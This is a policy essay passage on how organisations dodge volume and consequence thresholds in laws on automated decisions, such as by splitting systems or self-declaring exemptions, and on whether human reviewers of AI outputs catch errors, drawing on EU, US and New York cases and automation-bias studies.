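An organisation gains from splitting an activity when the split costs less than the duty it avoids. The agency refuses about 200,000 claims a year, which would take 20 caseworkers to decide. If each caseworker costs €60,000 a year, the duty costs €1.2 million a year. If each extra copy of the software costs €30,000 a year to run, twelve regional systems cost €330,000 a year more than one national system. The agency would therefore save €870,000 a year by splitting.

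The risk of getting caught changes the calculation. Suppose a regulator discovers the split with probability q, then enforces the duty anyway and adds a penalty F. Splitting pays only if

€330,000 + q × (€1,200,000 + F) < €1,200,000

Any penalty above €2.28 million removes the gain if q is 1 in 4, but the penalty must exceed €16.2 million if q is 1 in 20.

Software is also much cheaper to divide than most things older thresholds cover. A manufacturer who wants two small factories instead of a large one has to build the second, but the agency only needs another copy of a program it already has.

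### Forests, bogs and a ring road

EU law requires an environmental assessment before a government approves a project that is likely to have significant effects. For some kinds of project, governments may use size thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment. Ireland set its threshold for new forests at 70 hectares. To prevent splitting, applicants had to include any adjacent land they had planted in the previous three years. But several developers could each plant just under 70 hectares side by side without any of them needing an assessment.

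In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that Ireland's environmental assessment thresholds for forests, land reclamation and peat extraction broke EU law, partly because developers could avoid them by splitting projects. In the Burren, a limestone landscape with rare plants and ancient remains, a survey found 59 newly reclaimed sites covering 256 hectares. They averaged just over 4 hectares each, while the threshold was 100.

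Ireland replied that this was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000 hectares and that nobody had proved deliberate abuse. The Court considered such proof unnecessary because the rule's wording was enough to show the defect. That approach is sensible when many people are involved. The Burren's landowners may never have thought about the threshold, yet together they destroyed limestone pavement and archaeological sites without a single assessment.

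The Court also objected to thresholds based on size alone, since a small project can do irreversible damage in a sensitive place. It suggested different thresholds for different locations. A benefits law could similarly set a lower threshold for disability claims than for a winter fuel bonus.

Madrid's project on the M-30 ring road is a clearer case of splitting. According to JASPERS (2016), which advises governments on EU-funded projects, the project consisted of 15 sub-projects. Only one involved work on more than 5 kilometres of existing road, the length at which regional rules required an assessment. The European Court of Justice held in *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008) that splitting a project can't exempt it from assessment. The court later took the same approach to a power line that was longer than the 15-kilometre threshold in total but shorter than it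 within Austria.

Winning in court did not undo the damage. Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment* notes that the M-30 was almost complete by the time of the ruling. Ireland changed its law after 1999 but enforced it poorly. *Commission decides to refer Ireland to the Court of Justice* explains that the European Commission decided in June 2026 to sue again because people were still cutting peat without permission or an assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, Ireland's old threshold for peat. Ireland's environmental agency has acted against private operators on larger sites, but there is no local enforcement on smaller ones.

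### Cash deposits under $10,000

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury and add up what one customer deposits in a day. A customer with $50,000 could still avoid a report by depositing less than $10,000 a day for six days. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, a practice called structuring, even if the customer earned the money legally.

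Such a clause covers methods of splitting that legislators never thought of, but someone has to prove that the splitting was meant to avoid the threshold. Waldemar Ratzlaf paid a gambling debt with cheques from several banks, each for less than $10,000. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved that he knew splitting the payments this way was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year.

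The law then became easy to use against people who had earned their money legally. In 2013 the tax authorities seized nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only restaurant in Iowa and had kept her deposits below $10,000, though they later returned it. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed 278 structuring cases in 2017 and found that the money came from legal sources in 91% of them. In 2019 Congress restricted these seizures to money from crime or deposits that concealed another offence.

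### Mergers below the reporting line

US companies must tell the antitrust authorities before they complete a merger above a certain size. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes how Congress raised the minimum from $15 million to $50 million starting in 2001, which exempted many smaller deals. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared the newly exempt deals with other deals before and after the change. Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. He attributes effectively all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny.

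The companies' behavior shows that moving a line changes what people do below it, which matters for a consequence threshold. If the benefits agency raised its limit for automated cuts from €200 to €500 a month, managers might start proposing €400 cuts that they wouldn't have wanted to defend to a caseworker. The companies didn't need to split anything, so their behavior isn't evidence of salami-slicing.

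Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that counting mergers doesn't show that customers were worse off. Later research on dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that mergers exempt from notification concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Requiring notice of every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits for $10 million in costs, so at least in this industry, a threshold meant to save paperwork cost about 200 times as much as it saved.

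*Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* also reports that the buyers in unreported mergers, and their competitors, had better abnormal returns (share-price gains beyond what the wider market would explain). Competitors might gain because the whole industry can charge more, or just because investors expect them to be bought next.

There is also evidence that companies price deals to stay below the merger threshold. The threshold rises every year, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), so researchers can check whether deals follow it upwards. The article summarises research by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart, who found about 40% more deals just below the threshold than expected. These deals tended to have contract terms that left more room to assign a low value. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern. A cluster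 of systems with forecasts of 95,000 to 99,999 decisions would be a good reason for inspections.

### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on gaming an AI rule comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since 5 July 2023, the law has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have the tools independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025, *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*).

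Employers judge for themselves whether New York City's Local Law 144 covers them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* describes the law as applying to tools whose output "substantially assists or replaces" a human decision. The city's rules narrow this to tools whose score is the only factor, counts for more than any other factor, or overrides a person's conclusion. An employer that says it gives the score and the interview equal weight can therefore consider itself exempt, even if its recruiters weigh them differently in practice.

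For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may have used no such tool, decided that theirs wasn't covered, or broken the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance."

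In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, whereas the city's own department had found one (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

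Some of those employers may have misunderstood the law, so the 17 potential violations may not all be deliberate evasion. But they show that a regulator who relies on disclosure will mostly find the employers who disclose. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). It also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, which is a similar weakness (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

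Even an employer that accepts the duty has some control over the audit data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the law lets an employer leave out certain periods if it discloses the choice. An employer could omit the hiring season in which its tool did worst.

### The EU's self-assessed exemption

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the EU AI Act's exemption for procedural or preparatory work. If a provider qualifies, neither it nor its customers have any of the Act's high-risk duties. An employer choosing between two similar recruitment tools therefore has a reason to prefer the exempt one, and so is unlikely to question the provider's claim.

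Suppose the high-risk duties would cost a provider €150,000, documenting and registering an exemption costs €5,000, and the penalty for a false claim is €1 million. If authorities check 2% of claims and always recognise a false one, the expected cost of claiming falsely is €5,000 + 0.02 × (€1,000,000 + €150,000) = €28,000, since a provider that is caught pays the penalty and must still meet the duties. Authorities would have to check about one claim in eight to make complying cheaper than claiming falsely. These figures are invented, but the Act's high-risk duties do cost much more than documenting and registering an exemption.

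The register at least gives authorities a list to check. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the European Commission wanted to drop registration for exempt systems in 2026, but Parliament and the member states kept it in a simpler form. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, authorities can re-examine a claim to be exempt, order corrections and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But a provider that decides its tool isn't on the high-risk list doesn't register anything, which leaves the same gap as in New York.

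The draft guidelines are stricter about splitting. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about someone, the European Commission would treat them as one system. For example, a provider might divide a recruitment tool into one agent that extracts each applicant's work history, another that checks for missing qualifications and a third that ranks the applications. The first agent might be exempt on its own, but not as part of this chain. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as exempting only components that are genuinely separable, do procedural or preparatory work, and don't contribute to the high-risk purpose.

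Outsourcing wouldn't help a public body either, because the high-risk list also covers systems that contractors use on its behalf.

This approach covers several components that influence the same decision, but it doesn't clearly cover twelve regional systems that each decide about different people. Those systems don't need to be added together under the AI Act, because it has no volume threshold and each system would be high-risk by itself. A law with a threshold based on the number of decisions would need a rule for combining the systems' totals.

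### Twelve regional systems

If the benefits agency divides its 1,000,000 yearly decisions equally among twelve regional systems, each makes about 83,000. All twelve fall below the 100,000 trigger, even in a somewhat busier year, so no claimant gets a human decision. The software, the error rate and the €6 million yearly loss to households stay the same.

A legislature could close this gap by adding up systems that share a model, an owner or a purpose. The agency has several ways to divide the work, and each of these links fails for one of them:

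| How the agency divides the work | Total by model | Total by owner | Total by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve copies of one model, all run by the agency | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Twelve different models, all run by the agency | 83,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One model, run by twelve contractors | 1,000,000 | 83,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One model, run by the agency for twelve different benefits | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 83,000 |

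A rule that accepts any one of the three links covers every row, but it also covers organisations that have done nothing to avoid it. Suppose 300 small towns each use the same popular model for 5,000 parking permit decisions a year. Adding up the decisions by model gives 1.5 million, so every town would need people to decide its refusals. Adding them up by purpose alone would have the same effect even if every town used a different model.

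One solution is to require a second link, such as the same purpose plus either a common model or a common owner. This test would still cover the agency's first three arrangements, but it would need a broad definition of purpose, such as "deciding benefits", to cover the fourth. It would also still cover the towns, which share both a model and a purpose. A legislature could instead put the duties for the combined total on the model's provider, since only the provider can fix a shared error for all the towns at once.

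### What the defences cost

Adding up linked systems requires a register of who uses which model and for what. A public agency can compile one for its own offices in a few days, but a regulator would need every private company to report changes of supplier. Companies would consider some of that information confidential.

A rolling time window stops an organisation from restarting the count. Without one, the agency could run a "pilot" for 95,000 decisions, close it and open another. The count therefore has to continue for the same activity when the agency replaces or renames the software. A longer window is harder to wait out, but it also keeps an organisation under the duty long after its activity has shrunk. Ireland's three-year window still failed because it applied to each applicant separately, so a different developer could start from zero.

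A purpose-based clause, like the law against structuring, would let a regulator ignore a split made to avoid the threshold. The agency would reply that it has regional offices because claimants want to visit them, which might be true. The European Court of Justice's approach to projects is fairer and easier to apply, because it considers combined effects and doesn't require proof of motive. Regulators could consider motive only when setting the penalty.

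Graduated duties remove the sudden jump at 100,000 decisions, where one extra decision would require people to decide roughly 20,000 refusals, at a cost of €120,000 a year. But they don't necessarily stop agencies from splitting systems. Suppose caseworkers had to review none of a system's first 50,000 decisions and 10% of the rest. For a million decisions a year, one national system would need 95,000 reviews, while twelve regional systems would need only 40,000. Only a duty that is proportional from the first decision removes this advantage. If caseworkers reviewed 2% of all decisions, they would review 20,000 whether the agency had one system or twelve. But a small office with 10,000 decisions would then have to do 200 reviews, about 33 hours of work, and the law would no longer have a volume threshold.

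Random audits are the best defence against a false estimate. Suppose the threshold applied to expected losses above €1 million, and an agency reported an error rate of 0.3% when the real rate was 2%. Its reported loss would be €900,000 instead of €6 million. An auditor who rechecked 2,000 random cases would expect 6 errors if the agency was right, but would find about 40. At ten minutes a case, the audit would take one person about ten weeks. To catch relabelling, auditors also have to inspect organisations that say the law doesn't apply to them, which are much harder to list.

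A presumption of coverage puts that work on the organisation. Colorado, for example, presumes that if an employer looked at a score, the score influenced the decision. New York could go further by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses software to score applicants and, if so, why it considers the software exempt. Failing to file the statement would itself be a violation, which would resolve much of the uncertainty that Wright and colleagues found. Honest employers would bear most of the cost. If 5,000 of them each spent $400 on the statement, they would pay $2 million a year, and city staff would still have to review the suspicious statements.

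### Would a standard be harder to game?

If the law applied to systems with a "significant" effect on the public, the agency couldn't design twelve systems to stay just below the line, because nobody could say exactly where it was. A judge could consider the regional systems together and conclude that their combined effect hadn't changed. The legal scholar David Weisbach makes a related argument about tax in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). A rule that gives the wrong answer for a transaction does little harm while the transaction is rare, but taxpayers look for such transactions and make them common. Legislators then write more rules to close each gap. A broad standard against abuse lets the basic rules stay simpler.

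New York's experience is a strong reply. The phrase "substantially assists" gave employers room to decide that they were exempt without dividing or redesigning anything. A lawyer's opinion may be enough to get outside such a standard, even for an employer that would have to spend €330,000 on a reorganisation to get under a numerical threshold. The regulator then has to argue about what the standard means before it can argue about the facts.

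Vague wording also affects cautious and aggressive organisations differently. A careful agency might send every doubtful case to a caseworker, while a less careful one sends none and waits for someone to object. Under a numerical limit, both at least know when they are breaking the law.

A numerical threshold and a discretionary standard work better together if the number settles most cases. A law could require human decisions for systems that make at least 100,000 decisions a year, and let a regulator extend the duty to smaller systems that are linked or unusually harmful. Organisations above the threshold would have no grounds to dispute that the duty applied, and those below it would know that splitting a system might not exempt them. The regulator would need to publish its reasons for each extension, or extensions would be as unpredictable as decisions made under a standard alone.

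### Where a line can hold

A threshold is hardest to game when it counts something the organisation can't easily copy or rename. The benefits agency's €200 limit on cuts to a monthly payment comes close to meeting this standard. The agency could split a €380 cut into two cuts of €190, but if the law requires it to add up all cuts to one household over twelve months, the second cut would need a human decision. The agency already has the payment records to do this. If the limit applies to the money that reaches the household, calling a cut a "recovery" or an "adjustment" makes no difference. The household also sees the smaller payment and has good reason to complain.

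A limit on yearly volume needs more outside enforcement, because claimants can't see how many systems the agency runs. It can withstand splitting if a regulator keeps a reliable register, can count linked systems together, and inspects often enough that the expected penalty exceeds the savings from splitting. This seems achievable within a single government. For private companies that classify their own software, New York's results suggest that a volume limit would miss many of the organisations it was meant to cover, unless all of them had to declare whether it applied to them.

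Neither kind of limit does much to stop an organization from adding a person who only nominally makes the decision, wherever the threshold is set. Regulators can easily find the crudest cases from staffing records. If two clerks confirm 200,000 refusals a year, each has about one minute per file, and a regulator can reasonably treat those decisions as automated. But a regulator can't use those records to detect a clerk who spends ten minutes on every file and always agrees with the software.

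## Does a human decision above the threshold change the outcome?

If a benefits agency's software gets 2% of cases wrong, a caseworker who reviews 10,000 files a year will see about 200 mistakes. A caseworker who agrees with the software on every file misses all of them, so a threshold that sends cases to this caseworker adds cost and delay without changing any outcome.

### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's output even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't point it out. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both mistakes in an experiment with students doing a simulated flight task (*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, 1999). Students without an automated aid noticed 97% of the important events, while those with a usually reliable aid noticed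 only 59% of the events it failed to report.

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review of this research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as beginners and concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it. People were most likely to stop checking when other tasks competed for their attention, as they do in most benefits offices.

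### Experiments on people who review AI recommendations

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A consequence threshold adds a person to software that could decide alone, so it improves the outcome only if the two together do better than the software.

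Experiments since then have tested what happens when the advice is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on average, while the group with unaltered advice scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

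In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose applicants to interview with the help of a simulated AI. When the AI's recommendations showed no racial bias, or when there was no AI, participants chose equally qualified white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants chose applicants from that group up to 90% of the time. The participants were online volunteers with no job at stake, and following the AI was an easy way to choose between equal candidates.

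In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one.

In a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined whether a judge saw a risk score when setting bail in about 1,900 cases. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, reports that seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but that the score alone would have done worse than the judge. The judge also had information that was not part of the score, such as the police report.

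The other trial, MASAI, covered more than 100,000 women who had breast screening in Sweden. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk, two radiologists read the riskiest scans, and one read the rest. This cut the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group compared with 262 in the control group. In the final results, published in 2026, cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76).

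MASAI is the best evidence here that a threshold can help people use their time well. But at least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if software handled the low-risk scans alone. Radiologists also look at the image itself, whereas a caseworker may see only the records the software has already used.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies and argues that most wrongly assume people can reliably do the checking expected of them. Green also thinks the policies do harm, because a promise of human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt software the public would otherwise reject, and when the software fails, the blame tends to fall on the frontline worker instead of the officials who bought it.

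Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify the choice and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

The Dutch benefits scandal fits Green's argument, since officials reviewed the files that the risk model selected and families were still financially ruined. It is harder to test whether oversight rules make agencies adopt worse software. The best evidence would be records comparing agencies that approved a doubtful system because it came with a human reviewer with similar agencies that could not offer one. Green's argument also does not show that an agency should remove reviewers from a system it already uses. If caseworkers catch a fifth of the system's errors, removing those caseworkers without fixing the software leaves claimants worse off.

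### 1.2 seconds a case at Cigna

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna considered acceptable for it, and passed the mismatches to a doctor to sign off. A former Cigna doctor said that rejecting a batch of 50 requests took ten seconds.

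Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was simple sorting software, not AI, and helped pay doctors faster for routine procedures. It also said nobody was refused care, because the review took place after treatment. That last point is true, but a patient whose insurer won't pay can still get the bill.

Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors added almost nothing to the decisions. Most of the rejections may still have been correct if Cigna's list was accurate.

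### How the law tests for real review

Cigna's doctors presumably understood the program's output and had the authority to change the decision, but they would fail California's test of human involvement because they didn't analyse the output and other relevant information.

A tool falls outside California's rules if human review of its output passes the test. But Littler, a law firm that represents employers, notes that adequate review may be impractical when software ranks thousands of applicants for a few jobs. An employer that wrongly believes its review is adequate won't send the notices that might have led an applicant to question that review.

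California's draft rules covered software that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the agency changed this to "substantially replace" to focus on riskier uses and simplify compliance. The agency also deleted wording about evaluating the need for human involvement from the risk assessment rules. When businesses and others asked for more detail on how much involvement is enough, the agency replied that the definition, which sets no minimum time per case, was already clear.

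Colorado's rules ask for more evidence. To rebut the presumption that a score influenced a decision, an employer has to show what the person who decided actually did. According to Staney, relevant evidence includes:

- an independent review of substantial information other than the software's output
- the time reasonably necessary to carry it out
- the authority to conduct it
- expertise in the subject
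- a decision that went against the output

The last item is useful only when there are many decisions. If a good reviewer would disagree with the software in 1% of cases, an employer with 20 decisions a year has an 82% chance of seeing no disagreement that year (0.99²⁰). At 10,000 decisions, no disagreement would be a clear warning. An employer could also overrule the software occasionally just to create a record.

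The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), an August draft, considered whether the person saw the primary evidence or only the AI's output. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, one of the two standards the state was considering would also let an employer rebut the presumption if the person had recorded a judgement before seeing the output. Recording a judgement first is a sensible precaution against automation bias, and it leaves a record of how often people change their minds to match the software. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to work through the file without help.

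### California's law on discipline and dismissal

California's SB 947 comes closer to a consequence threshold, because a human reviewer must corroborate an automated system's output before an employer relies primarily on it to discipline or dismiss someone. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) also bars employers from relying solely on such a system for these decisions and from using an output that the reviewer fails to corroborate or finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

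An earlier version of the bill required an "independent investigation", according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The final text lets the reviewer use either outside information, such as personnel files and interviews, or the data behind the software's output. If warehouse software recommended dismissing a worker whose scanner was idle for an hour, a manager could confirm the hour in the scanner's log and approve the dismissal without finding out that the scanner was broken.

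SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) compares this with a dispute about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore. In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors. Amazon later denied dismissing people automatically and said supervisors could override the process. That power means a supervisor could have changed the result, but it doesn't show that any supervisor ever looked into a case.

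Under SB 947, once someone shows that an automated system played a part in a decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. But workers can't sue under SB 947 themselves, and the civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a manager's time costs $45 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $15, so skipping it saves money only if the chance of a penalty is below 3%. A two-hour investigation costs $90, so skipping it saves money if the chance is below 18%. The penalty alone therefore encourages quick checks more than thorough ones, though courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which would make skipping riskier.

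### Where to set the level

A review is worth its cost if

p × L × c > k

where p is the probability that the software is wrong, L is the loss if it is, c is the share of errors that the reviewer catches, and k is the cost of the review. Dividing by p × c gives the level: a person should decide when L is greater than k / (p × c).

A caseworker at the benefits agency who costs €60,000 a year and works about 1,667 hours costs €36 an hour, so a 20-minute review costs €12. If 2% of decisions are wrong and caseworkers catch half the errors, review is worth its cost when an error would cost at least €12 / (0.02 × 0.5) = €1,200. A wrong cut of €200 a month costs a household that much if it takes six months to correct. On these assumptions, the agency's limit of €200 a month is about right.

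If caseworkers caught only 10% of errors, the threshold would rise to €6,000, or €1,000 a month. Under the formula, the agency would then review fewer cases because each review achieves so little, but it might do better to find out why the reviews are failing. L should also include losses beyond the missing payments. If one wrong cut in 100 leads to an eviction that costs a family €30,000, that adds an average of €300 to L.

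The formula leaves out correct decisions that a reviewer changes by mistake. Suppose caseworkers review 1,000 proposed cuts of €200 a month, and each mistake lasts six months. They catch 10 of the 20 wrong cuts, which saves households €12,000. But if they also reverse 1% of the 980 correct cuts, the agency overpays about €11,800, and the reviews themselves cost €12,000. Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to underpay a household than to overpay one by the same amount. Many people would say several times worse. If it is three times worse, the €12,000 saved counts as €36,000, which is more than the roughly €23,800 spent on overpayments and reviews.

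### What ten caseworkers can review

If the agency sends 5% of its 1,000,000 yearly decisions to caseworkers, they have 50,000 files to review each year. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 16,700 hours, or the work of ten full-time staff.

Lowering the threshold so that 10% of decisions go to a person can prevent less loss, because the same ten caseworkers then have only 10 minutes for each file instead of 20. Suppose the first 50,000 cases contain 2,000 errors that cost €2,000 each, and the next 50,000 contain 1,000 errors that cost €800 each. With 20 minutes a file, caseworkers catch half the errors in the first group and prevent €2 million of losses. If they catch only 30% in 10 minutes, reviewing both groups prevents €1.44 million. The lower threshold prevents more loss only if caseworkers still catch at least 42% of the errors in 10 minutes a file.

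The agency can estimate the share of errors caseworkers catch by putting files with known errors into their normal workload. With 200 such files, the estimate would be accurate to within about 7 percentage points. The agency should run this test at several speeds before it changes the threshold, and have a second team recheck some of the decisions caseworkers reversed. The planted errors must resemble real ones, or caseworkers will learn to recognize the test files instead of the errors.

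### If the software is better than the reviewer

A strong objection to requiring human decisions is that people may make the results worse. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses, and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, which also put it well ahead of the doctors who could use it. Models have improved a great deal since then.

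As software improves, it also becomes harder for reviewers to correct more mistakes than they make. If the benefits agency's error rate fell to 0.5%, only five of 1,000 proposed cuts would be wrong. A caseworker who caught half of them but reversed 1% of the correct cuts would fix two or three mistakes and make about ten. To fix more mistakes than they made, the caseworker could wrongly reverse no more than about one in 400 correct cuts.

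This objection is about averages, and a person may still be better in the cases that reach the threshold. The judge in Wisconsin did better than the score, and a caseworker can phone a claimant to ask about a missing payslip. An agency could test this by having caseworkers and the software decide the same few thousand cases above the threshold, with neither shown the other's decisions. A panel would then investigate their disagreements before any cut took effect. If the software made clearly fewer wrongful cuts and clearly fewer wrongful payments, accuracy would be a reason to remove the caseworker.

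Defenders of human decisions reply that they serve purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses an income should be able to get reasons, dispute them, and have an official take responsibility for the answer. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who commented on Colorado's rules in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, argues that people invited to appeal must also be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong. A more accurate system can still leave the 0.5% of people it treats wrongly without these protections.

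A reviewer who only signs off on an AI's decision doesn't provide accountability. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they don't control. A caseworker who has to answer for a decision needs the power to change it and a way to report a faulty rule to someone who can fix it.

Accountability does not always require a human decision in advance. A prompt appeal with clear reasons could give a claimant the same explanation and chance to object, and cost less. The case for requiring a human decision first is strongest when the harm is irreversible or the people affected are unlikely to appeal. An agency could compare the two approaches by randomly assigning claimants to a human decision or to a software decision with a fast appeal. It could then measure how many claimants can explain why they lost money, how many errors get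 corrected and how quickly, and how often a complaint leads to a change in the rule. If the appeal did as well on all of these measures, the agency would have little reason to require a human decision first for cuts it can fully repay.
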